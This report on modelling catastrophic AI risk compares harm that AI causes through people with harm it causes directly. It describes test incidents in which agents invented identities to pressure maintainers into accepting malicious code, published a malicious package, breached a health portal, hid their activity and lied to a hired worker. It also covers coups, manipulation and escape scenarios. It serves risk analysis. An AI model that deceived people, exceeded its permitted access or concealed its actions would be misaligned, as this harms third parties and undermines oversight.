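# AI harm through human action and through direct AI action in catastrophic risk models

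## The two kinds of harm and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial intelligence (AI) can contribute to a catastrophe in two ways. A system can change what a person believes or wants, leading that person to do the damage, or it can do the damage itself through software or machines it controls. Anyone who estimates catastrophic risk from AI has to model both, and they require quite different knowledge. Modeling the first draws on persuasion research and the study of political violence. Modeling the second depends mostly on knowing what the system can do and what its operators have connected it to.

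Nearly all the systems in question are built on a language model, a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how people use words, and can therefore write, answer questions and hold a conversation. The model is a chatbot when people use it through a chat window, and becomes an AI agent when it is given tools to browse the web, run code or send messages. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can use tools and interact with its surroundings to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. One model can serve as both chatbot and agent, so a developer who releases it may have to worry about both routes to harm.

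### Threat models and risk models

A threat model is a description, step by step, of how a source of danger could lead to a harm. An invented one might run like this:

1. Over several months a chatbot agrees with a user who suspects that the regional water company is poisoning its customers.
2. The user comes to believe it, and to think that violence against the company would be right.
3. He gets into a treatment works and sabotages it.
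4. Thousands of people fall ill, and hundreds die before anyone finds the cause.

The chatbot's behaviour is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. The change in the user is radicalization, the process of coming to support or commit violence for a cause.

A risk model puts sizes on the steps. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as two jobs that belong together: setting out the causal steps from a hazard (the source of the danger) to the harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. With made-up figures for the water case, suppose that a million users a year have conversations like the one in step 1, that one in 1,000 of them comes to favour violence, that one in 1,000 of those attempts sabotage, and that one attempt in 100 succeeds. The expected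 number of disasters is then

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.01 a year,

or one a century. Each fraction has to be conditional on the steps before it. People angry enough to attempt sabotage may also prepare more carefully than most, so a success rate from some other population would be wrong. Published estimates tend to overlook such dependencies, as Touzet and colleagues complain. They also object to treating a model's capabilities as if those were the risk. A test score for persuasiveness would help to fill in one fraction in the line above and would leave the others blank.

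Researchers have not agreed on terms. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, found no universally accepted definition of risk modelling. Chin, like Touzet and colleagues, uses "threat modelling" only for cases with an adversary, such as a terrorist group. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use "threat model" for any specific way harm might come about, whether or not anyone intends it. The wider sense is more convenient for comparing the two routes, since there is no adversary behind the chatbot in the water example.

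A catastrophic risk model is a risk model that ends in harm on a very large scale, though people disagree about how large. Chin puts the threshold at something like several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global political order. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on large AI developers, sets it far lower. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The list does not include talking a person into violence. The water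 disaster would therefore apparently fall outside the definition, even though it would kill enough people to qualify, because the chatbot gave no technical help and took no action of its own.

### Who performs the damaging act

In human-mediated harm, a person whose beliefs or choices an AI changed commits the final damaging act, as the water saboteur does. In direct AI action, an AI performs that act through its tools with no human decision in between, as when an agent with access to the treatment works' controls shuts off the disinfection. In a mixed case, the AI acts on its own but needs a person's consent or help at some step. For example, an agent without a password might trick an engineer into giving it one. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute did something similar in July 2026, inventing online identities to press a software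 maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

Lawyers would call the saboteur's action an intervening act, meaning another person's later act that comes between the original cause and the harm. There is no such act when the agent itself is at the controls.

Who performs a harmful act is a separate question from who intended the harm. Many researchers divide AI risks into misuse, where a person deliberately uses the system to hurt others, and misalignment, where harm occurs without the user intending it. Either can involve harm through human action or direct AI action. A thief who sends an agent to empty strangers' bank accounts is misusing it, but the agent takes the money. A chatbot that has learned to flatter because users reward flattery may be misaligned, but people would commit any violence that resulted.

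### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Suppose the agent at the water company needs the engineer's password. The agent could get it in several ways, and researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, have given these methods names that others now use. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) laid out the scheme, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) restated it for use in experiments.

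Persuasion is a broad term for any influence that is meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour and that the person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. For example, an AI agent might show an engineer true readings from a failing pump and ask for access to fix it. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. If the agent plays on the engineer's guilt about an old accident until he gives in, it has manipulated him even if everything it said was true. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief, as when the agent poses as a colleague. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it forcibly narrows a person's options without changing how he weighs them, as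 when the agent threatens to publish the engineer's private messages.

These definitions come from work on humans and fit machines imperfectly. Akbulut and colleagues write of "deliberately" circumventing someone's capacity to reason, which presupposes something like intent, and Jones and Bergen report an ongoing controversy over whether language models have beliefs or intentions. One solution is to define manipulation by its likely effect, which doesn't require the model to have intent. For El-Sayed and colleagues, an output is manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade that person's decision-making. Jones and Bergen instead define strategic deception by a pattern of behaviour, in which a system can produce true answers when instructions or rewards favour them but produces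 false ones when those are favoured. For a risk model, the effect-based definition is probably enough, because the harm is the same whether or not the system intended it.

Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups philosophers' accounts into three rough families: manipulation bypasses or undermines reason, is a kind of trickery, or is pressure that stops short of coercion. All of them have trouble with some cases. Defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes nagging and guilt trips, which the target can hardly fail to notice. If it is any influence that does not work through reasons, it includes graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing up for a job interview. The trickery account covers Iago's deception of Othello but not peer pressure. Some philosophers say manipulation can be either trickery or pressure,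 which covers most of the cases but doesn't explain what they have in common.

Real conversations are even harder to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise but also shames the client about his body. Jones and Bergen describe arguments that use true facts selected to suit the speaker's case. The measured rate of manipulation by a model therefore depends heavily on the definition used, and figures from two laboratories may not be comparable.

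Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two harms that manipulation can do. Process harm is damage to the person's own reasoning, and on their account every act of manipulation involves it, whatever the result. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation works and the new belief or behaviour goes against the target's interests. Most victims of a catastrophe are people other than the target, so the definition has to be broadened to cover them. The stand-in measures are propensity (how often a model tries to manipulate) for process harm and efficacy (how often people change as a result) for outcome harm. In the team's experiments, propensity did not reliably predict efficacy. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act focuses on outcomes, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

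A catastrophic risk model also concerns outcomes, so the moral ranking of the methods can mislead. Most ethicists regard rational persuasion as permissible, but it can still cause harm. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, good arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, without any way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. An analyst who counted only manipulation would miss harms caused by honest arguments based on incomplete facts.

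### Three ways of contributing through a person

An AI can change what a person wants, as when a user with no interest in violence comes, after months of conversation, to wish the water company's managers dead. It can change what he believes, as when a user who always thought it right to stop a poisoner becomes convinced that the company is one. It can also give him the means to act, as when a user who already hates the company learns from the model how to disable the plant. Researchers call this last contribution uplift, meaning knowledge or skill from an AI that lets a person do what he could not do before. Changing beliefs and giving means overlap slightly, since instructions are also things a person believes. The difference is whether the belief bears on whether to act or on how to act.

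Human-caused harm is hardest to compare with direct AI action when AI changes what people want or believe. Uplift is better studied and provides a point of comparison. Chin lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control as the basis of the capability tests that leading developers typically run, and California's law explicitly names expert-level help with weapons. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader and lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

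Uplift is also easier to test. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with the AI and with a baseline such as ordinary internet access. Experimenters can use the same design to study changes in beliefs and wants, but they cannot ethically induce real harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. They have to measure small, harmless changes and extrapolate to dangerous ones.

### Counterfactuals and base rates

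The baseline group in an uplift study represents the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the AI's contribution. If the saboteur would have reached the same conclusion a week later from an internet forum, the chatbot added little, even if the transcripts look damning. California's SB 53 includes a test of this kind. It excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the public can already get that information, in substantially similar form, from a source other than such a model.

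A base rate is how common something is in a population, before considering evidence about any particular case. If, for illustration, there were one attack a year for every million adults, a chatbot with 100 million adult users would have about 100 attackers among them each year even if it had no effect on anyone, and reporters would find chat logs for many of them. If the chatbot raised the rate by 5 percent, it would cause five extra attacks a year, but nobody could see this effect in the totals because chance alone typically moves a count of this size by about ten from one year to the next.

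It is usually easier to tell what would have happened without the AI when the AI acts directly, because an agent's logs can show which command shut off the disinfection. Even then, an attacker might have got in using other tools instead.

### The questions in order

An analyst assessing a scenario has to work through the following questions, roughly in this order. For direct AI action, questions about the system's abilities and access replace the third and fourth questions.

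1. Who performs the final damaging act: a person, an AI, or an AI with a person's help?
2. What are the steps from the model's output to mass harm, and where could the chain break?
3. How much does the AI change what people believe and do, compared with the counterfactual?
4. How often do people with such beliefs go on to commit violence, given the base rate?
5. Who bears causal and moral responsibility if a person's intervening act stands between the AI and the harm?
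6. What traces would the harm leave while it was developing, and who could notice them in time?
7. Which safeguards would stop it, and at which step?
8. At what capability threshold (the level of model ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards) should those safeguards apply, and which scenarios should come first?

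## Sorting a scenario by who performs the harmful act

An analyst who misclassifies a scenario will look up the wrong numbers. How often people change their minds and turn violent matters a great deal for the water saboteur but is irrelevant when an AI agent controls the plant. Many scenarios fall between the two classes because an AI agent does most of the work and a person, who may know nothing of the plan, does the rest.

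### Five questions about a scenario

The following questions sort most cases. They work best on one route to harm at a time, since a single incident can contain several.

1. Who performs the last damaging act? If it is an AI, did it need anyone's consent or help to get that far?
2. Did that person understand what he was doing?
3. Did the AI pursue an aim of its own, its operator's aim, or none?
4. Could the person really have refused?
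5. How many such people does the plan need?

If the AI acts directly, only the first question and the question about aims apply. In a mixed case, the other questions are about the person whose help the AI needed. A case is usually human-mediated if a person performs the last act, but it can be mixed if an AI agent planned the whole thing.

People who carry out a harmful act can understand it to different degrees. The water saboteur knows that he is sabotaging a treatment works and is wrong only about whether the company deserves it. A courier whom an agent pays to leave a parcel at the works may not know that there is any sabotage. To model the saboteur, the analyst has to estimate how many people could come to favour violence, whereas the courier could be anyone willing to deliver a parcel for money, which is a vastly larger group.

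An aim here is whatever result the system's behaviour keeps heading towards when something gets in the way, whether or not the system wants anything. If extremists run a chatbot to recruit saboteurs, the aim is theirs. A chatbot that merely flatters a suspicious user has no aim regarding the waterworks. An agent that seizes the plant's computers for some purpose nobody gave it has an aim of its own. In a common intermediate pattern, the operator sets the goal and the agent picks means that the operator would have forbidden.

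The answer helps predict what happens after a setback. A flattering chatbot will not look for a second user if the first loses interest, but an agent with an aim may well try someone else. The courier performs the last act, so his case also fits the definition of human-mediated harm, but it belongs with the mixed cases because the agent can hire another courier if he turns the job down.

A person has a real chance to refuse only if he knows there is something to refuse, has time to think about it, and can say no without ruining himself. An approval button alone doesn't ensure this. An engineer who approves an agent's requests 200 times a day has formally consented to each one, but may not have had time to consider it. An engineer whom the agent is blackmailing can refuse, but may be ruined as a result. A risk model needs to include how often people refuse under conditions like these.

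The number of people matters because of simple probability. Suppose that each person the agent approaches agrees with probability p, independently of the others. A plan that needs all of k people to agree gets their agreement with probability

pᵏ,

while a plan that needs any one of n people gets it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the chance p that any one person helps is 0.1, a plan that needs three specific people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all of them. A plan that needs only one accomplice and can try 20 people has an 88 percent chance of finding one. These figures assume that each person's decision is independent, which is doubtful in practice. People warn each other, which lowers the later chances, and an agent can reuse a story that has already worked, which raises them.

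### Where existing schemes put harm done through people

Several well-known schemes classify AI risks by cause. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), classifies each risk by entity (whether an AI or a human causes it), intent (whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal) and timing (whether it arises before or after deployment). The compilers coded 1,480 of the 1,725 risks collected from published documents. Another 136 (about 8%) came with too little information about entity, intent or timing.

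The entity variable is hard to code for human-mediated harm because different entries can each correctly describe one part of the causal chain. A coder could enter the water sabotage as human and intentional, because the man meant to do it, or as AI and unintentional, because the chatbot's developer did not want it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, start from the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accident (the system behaves in unintended ways). They add a third category, structure, which covers how AI changes the conditions under which people and states act, and how those conditions shape AI in turn. They object that the usual division focuses on the last step of the causal chain and so hides chances to intervene earlier.

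That complaint applies to any procedure that starts by asking who performs the last damaging act. The later questions partly address it by covering what the person understood and what the AI was aiming for, but they don't cover why the water company gave an agent access to its controls. Perhaps its competitors had done so and it could not afford the extra staff. An analyst has to record such conditions separately, because a single condition can make several routes to harm more likely at once.

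The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues put influence and manipulation under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks. The table below applies all three schemes to versions of the water case. Some placements are debatable, especially in the second row.

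| Version of the water case | Entity and intent (MIT) | Misuse, accident or structure | Malicious use, malfunction or systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremists use a chatbot to talk a man into sabotage | Human, intentional | Misuse | Malicious use |
| A chatbot flatters a man into sabotage, which nobody intended | Human, intentional; or AI, unintentional | Accident, or structure if many users are affected | Malfunction or systemic risk |
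| An agent tricks an engineer out of a password and shuts off the disinfection | AI; intent depends on the goal | Accident | Malfunction |
| An agent that already has access shuts off the disinfection | AI; intent depends on the goal | Accident | Malfunction |

The top two rows are both human-mediated harm with the same final act, but they fall into different categories because the schemes give so much weight to intent. The bottom two rows share every label, even though an alert engineer could have prevented the harm in only one of them. These schemes are useful for cataloguing risks and dividing up policy work, but a risk modeller who borrows their categories still has to account for the people involved in each scenario.

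### The UK test of July 2026

The incident in which an agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer is an unusually well-documented mixed case. It happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, during a test of how well seven models could hack. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the challenge 122 times, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

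In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then noticed that a machine on the test network was contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and tried to reach that machine through a GitHub project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code and posed as a human when it wrote to the maintainers. When they did not accept the change, it created another identity to vouch for the change. A member of the public suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the maintainers got a warning. When the agent was challenged in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

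The maintainers never accepted the change. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the run ended when the agent used up its text budget while still pressing them to accept it. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

The test conditions limit what anyone can infer from this. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents did not resemble the products the public can use. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that an error in the instructions ruled out the intended solution, which made success within the rules very difficult, if not impossible. The error doesn't fully explain the behaviour,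 since AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in some runs with correct instructions.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. A modeller should therefore not treat the observed rate of 21 percent (nine of 43 runs) as the chance that a fresh run goes wrong.

One could say that the maintainer performed the last damaging act by approving the code, or that the agent did by exploiting the machines that later ran it. The case is mixed either way, because the agent was running the plan but could not complete it without a person's consent.

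One question is whether the person understood what they were approving. A maintainer who approved the change would have been wrong about who was asking and what the code did. Lawyers might disagree about whether such an approval is an intervening act.

AISI attributes the agent's behaviour to persistent pursuit of the task AISI had set. The agent was therefore pursuing its operator's goal, though it chose on its own to use deception.

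**Could the person have refused?** The maintainer could refuse, and did. The agent applied pressure but apparently made no threats. The refusal protected the project but didn't end the attempt, as one would expect from an agent pursuing a goal.

One person's approval would have been enough for the plan to succeed. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

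Another part of the same attack would have been direct AI action if it had worked. The agent planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and carry them out. One AI would then have misled another, possibly with no human decision in between.

### Did the agent know that its targets were real?

During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it. AISI and Anthropic both tested this by replaying the run without real internet access, and published their results in October 2026.

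In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, written for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information to its working notes, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real. After about four, the agent would usually acknowledge, if asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. It still went on attacking in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

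The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence to support the conclusion that lets it continue the task. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

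Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from early points, the model began the attack in 83 percent of replays. That fell to 13 percent when researchers edited the model's previous reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent when the transcript made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic hypothesizes that this is due to "momentum," in which the agent's notes and past actions imply that someone has already approved its course.

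The two sets of results are compatible if timing matters, since AISI intervened just before the attack began in earnest. But timing may not fully explain the difference, because Anthropic changed the model's reasoning, while AISI changed the facts in the model's notes. For sorting purposes, the findings make a simple mistake about who was real an unlikely explanation. They also suggest that telling an agent "I'm a real person, please stop" may not do much once it is committed.

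Mythos 5 is not the only model that does this. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
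| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The two zeros are not equally reassuring. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned about practical obstacles, so it might go further in an easier setting. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. However, the newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, and a model's good behaviour when it suspects a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra might behave better than its figure suggests if it took the setting to be real, since in 89 percent of its runs it reasoned that the results it was getting were fabricated.

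### A package, a health portal and a false tip

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a different test in which Mythos 5 got further. The agent was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the agent then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

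The agent performed the last damaging act itself, without having to persuade anyone first. People may have unwittingly helped by choosing to install the package on some of those 15 machines, but the agent did not need any particular person's approval. The case is therefore direct AI action or very close to it. In the GitHub case, the same model also tried to spread malicious code to complete a hacking task, but a human had to approve the code, and no machine received it from the project. Two runs cannot establish much, but these results are what we would expect if human review makes a real difference.

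The package case also shows how easy it is to misjudge a model's aim by relying on its own explanation. What the model does when the evidence changes is a better guide. In July, Anthropic attributed this incident and two others mainly to operational failure, because the models had described the internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. In replays, Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. An older model, Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

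An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The agent gained access on its own, so this counts as direct AI action unless it turns out that someone let it in. On that reading, no person carried out the breach, so the model does not need to cover whether someone understood the act or could have refused. It includes people only after the breach, when they might have limited the damage if they had known about it.

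Misbehaving agents can cause harm through human action as well as directly. Bot Mutiny also reports that a Claude model under test sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. If detectives had arrested someone because of it, they would have performed the harmful act in good faith and without being radicalized.

### Agents that get people to work for them

The best-known early example of an AI recruiting a person comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). In a test by the non-profit Alignment Research Center, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked him to solve a CAPTCHA. Websites use these puzzles to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle.

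A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and carried out actions on the model's behalf, though the model came up with the lie. Retellings in which an AI hired a human by itself therefore overstate what happened. It is a simple mixed case because the worker understood the task but not who wanted it done, he was free to refuse, and there were thousands of other workers to ask.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world without a researcher's help. Workers there know that the client may be a machine, so an agent does not need to lie about being human, but they may still not know what larger plan their task belongs to.

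Dividing a plot into tasks that look innocent weakens a traditional protection against large crimes, which is the difficulty of recruiting willing accomplices. If a plot needs five people who understand it, and each would agree with probability 0.1, the chance that all five agree is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the organiser can split the same plot into five innocent-looking errands, and each worker accepts with probability 0.95, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. Some plans can't be divided this neatly, and some errands look suspicious however they are described. Still, the number of people in a plan is of little use to an analyst who doesn't know how much each of them would have to understand.

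### When a mixed case goes into one box

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious code change would do serious damage half the time if a project accepted it, and that a deceived maintainer accepts such a change 5 percent of the time. The chance of damage per attempt is

0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025.

An analyst who files the case under direct AI action considers only the agent's technical skill and estimates 0.5, which is 20 times too high. Her estimate also wouldn't change if the next model were twice as good at posing as a colleague, although the true figure would double.

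Filing the scenario under human-mediated harm leads to a worse error in the other direction. The analyst uses statistics on radicalization to estimate how many maintainers might come to want to spread malicious code, but the maintainer in this scenario only had to be fooled. If one maintainer in 100,000 fits her description, she gets 0.5 × 0.00001, or 5 in a million, and concludes that the scenario is hardly worth modelling.

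Incident records can have a similar gap. *Incident 1633*, the AI Incident Database's entry for the July case, lists OpenAI and Anthropic as developers, AISI as deployer, and open-source maintainers among the parties harmed. The summary credits AISI with detecting and containing the activity but does not mention that a maintainer turned the code down. Anyone using such entries to estimate how often human refusal stops an agent would need to check the original reports.

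Testing can also miss mixed cases if one team measures persuasion on volunteers and another measures hacking on simulated networks. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had not seen this kind of social engineering against real people in any earlier incident or internal evaluation. The behaviour appeared in a hacking test and combined two abilities that developers often test separately.

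## Setting out the steps from influence to catastrophe

A chatbot does not hurt anybody just by changing one person's mind. Its influence could kill thousands or millions of people only if something amplified it, such as command of an army, access to a secured system, a crowd, a weapon, or the way a society decides what is true. The table below compares these five routes to catastrophe with direct AI action. Its figures for people and time are rough judgments, since nobody has seen any of these routes play out in full.

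| Route | People the AI must sway | Time needed | What usually stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of power | One to a few dozen | Days in a crisis, after months or years of building trust | Advisers, rivals, courts, officers who refuse orders |
| Insiders | One to about ten | Weeks to months | Colleagues, rules requiring two signatures, access logs |
| Crowds | Thousands | Weeks to years | Most people stay at home; police; quarrels among organisers |
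| Lone attackers | One, out of a very large pool | Months to years | Lack of skill, materials or persistence |
| Collective judgement | Most of a society, each of them slightly | Years to decades | Rival sources of information, elections, growing wariness |
| Direct AI action | None | Minutes to years | Access, resources, the physical world |

### Plans that need everyone and plans that need anyone

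With larger numbers, a plan that can use anybody becomes much more likely to get the help it needs than one that depends on particular people. If a plan needs five particular people, each of whom would comply with probability 0.3, all five comply 0.24 percent of the time (0.3⁵). If it needs any one of 1,000 people, each of whom would comply with probability 0.001, at least one complies 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A system that persuades only one person in 1,000 can therefore be far more dangerous than one that persuades three in ten, if the first can use anybody and the second needs all five of its targets.

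Both figures are again based on the assumption that people decide independently, which is especially doubtful when everyone is talking to the same model. The model uses similar arguments on everybody, while a hundred human recruiters would argue differently from one another and perform unevenly from day to day. If a new version of the model is more flattering, it is more flattering to all its users at once.

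If half of all model versions persuade each person with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability 0.1, the average is still 0.3, but the chance of persuading all five people rises to 1.6 percent, more than six times the earlier figure. For the plan that needs one person in 1,000, if nine versions in ten are harmless and the tenth gives each user a 0.01 chance of complying, the average is still 0.001, but the chance of getting at least one person falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent. The expected number of people who comply hasn't changed, but when anyone complies, about ten people do, which is worse for police and hospitals that can handle one attack but not ten. However, a developer who notices the problem can fix it for every user at once.

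### Swaying the people who hold power

A chain through a national leader might go as follows:

1. The leader's office starts to use an AI system for advice.
2. The leader comes to trust it more than the human advisers.
3. In a crisis, the system recommends something catastrophic, such as a first strike.
4. The leader gives the order.
5. Other people carry it out.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included social manipulation among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take over the world. An AI with this superpower could recruit supporters, persuade governments to adopt a policy, or talk its keepers into releasing it. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

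The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that much less would be enough. Lenin and Hitler took over states with ordinary human abilities, so an AI could back a "portfolio" of ambitious people and drop the ones who get nowhere. It might not need politicians. The heads of AI companies are already inclined to expect good things from AI, and one who began acting for an AI could give it access to hundreds of millions of users and to software that runs almost everywhere.

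The essay grew out of an argument with a friend, who objected that people adapt. The friend argued that a computer can be compromised from one minute to the next, but a society notices strange events and pushes back, and everyone else who wants power is already competing for it. The historical examples only partly answer this objection. They show that a person can seize a state by persuasion and organisation, but not how often such attempts succeed, because history books record little about the thousands of people who tried to do what Lenin did and failed. An AI could improve its odds by backing many candidates, but that would also give more people a chance to notice.

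Experiments on AI in international crises are mostly relevant to step 3. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight countries, all run by the same language model, and repeated the simulation with five different models. Each country could choose actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and on rare occasions a model used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams of national security experts and to models imitating such teams. The overall pattern of responses was similar, but the models differed from the experts on particular actions and could be more aggressive.

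In both experiments the models chose the actions themselves, so neither measured how often a real leader would follow a model's advice over a general's objections. That rate is the most important number for estimating the risk from this chain of steps. A model that recommends a strike in one crisis out of 20 adds almost no risk if leaders ignore it. But if two rival governments consult the same model, both could get the same bad advice in the same week.

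Step 5 has traditionally been a strong protection, because soldiers and officials can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove it. People plotting a coup have always needed others to fight for them and to keep the state running afterwards, but AI systems could take over much of that work. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns of systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties built in, and a handful of people controlling all access to the most powerful models. In the five-person example, replacing two of the people with obedient AI systems raises the chance of success from 0.24 percent (0.3⁵) to 2.7 percent (0.3³). Replacing people in this way only works once armies and ministries rely on such systems, and a rival faction may have AI of its own. A coup of this kind is also a step towards direct AI action, although a human gives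 the orders.

### Recruiting insiders

An insider already has the access that an AI lacks. The AI has to find such a person, win his trust or gain leverage over him, and ask for what it needs, perhaps starting with something small. The insider then has to do what it asks, and his colleagues have to miss what he did until it is too late to undo. The agent that AISI tested in July 2026 failed when the software maintainer refused its request.

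The best-known attempt to test whether an AI could persuade a guard to release it is the AI-box experiment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, devised it in 2002 after people told him that a superintelligent AI would be safe if it could communicate only by text. He played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and they talked for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none, and won $10 or $20 for doing so. The first two gatekeepers let the AI out.

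Neither side has revealed what was said, because the rules required secrecy. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports playing three more times for much larger sums, winning the first and losing the other two. He therefore won three of the five games, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

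Several of the rules made the test easier or harder than real recruitment. The rules he wrote after the second game require the gatekeeper to keep talking, whereas a real guard can walk away. The gatekeeper is also alone and can't consult friends. On the other hand, the AI is played by only a human, who can't bribe or threaten the gatekeeper in real life, and a trick that would free a real AI doesn't count unless the gatekeeper chooses to release it. A fair reading is that some intelligent people who felt certain they would refuse gave in within hours, which is a good reason to distrust anyone's confidence that he could never be persuaded.

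Yudkowsky suggested a variant with a committee of gatekeepers, in which the AI would have to convince either all of them or a majority. The choice matters more than one might expect. This table gives the AI's chance of success if each member decides independently:

| Chance of persuading each person | One gatekeeper | Majority of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 16% | 0.24% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 68% | 8% |

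Once the AI can persuade most people, a committee that votes by majority is actually worse than a single guard.

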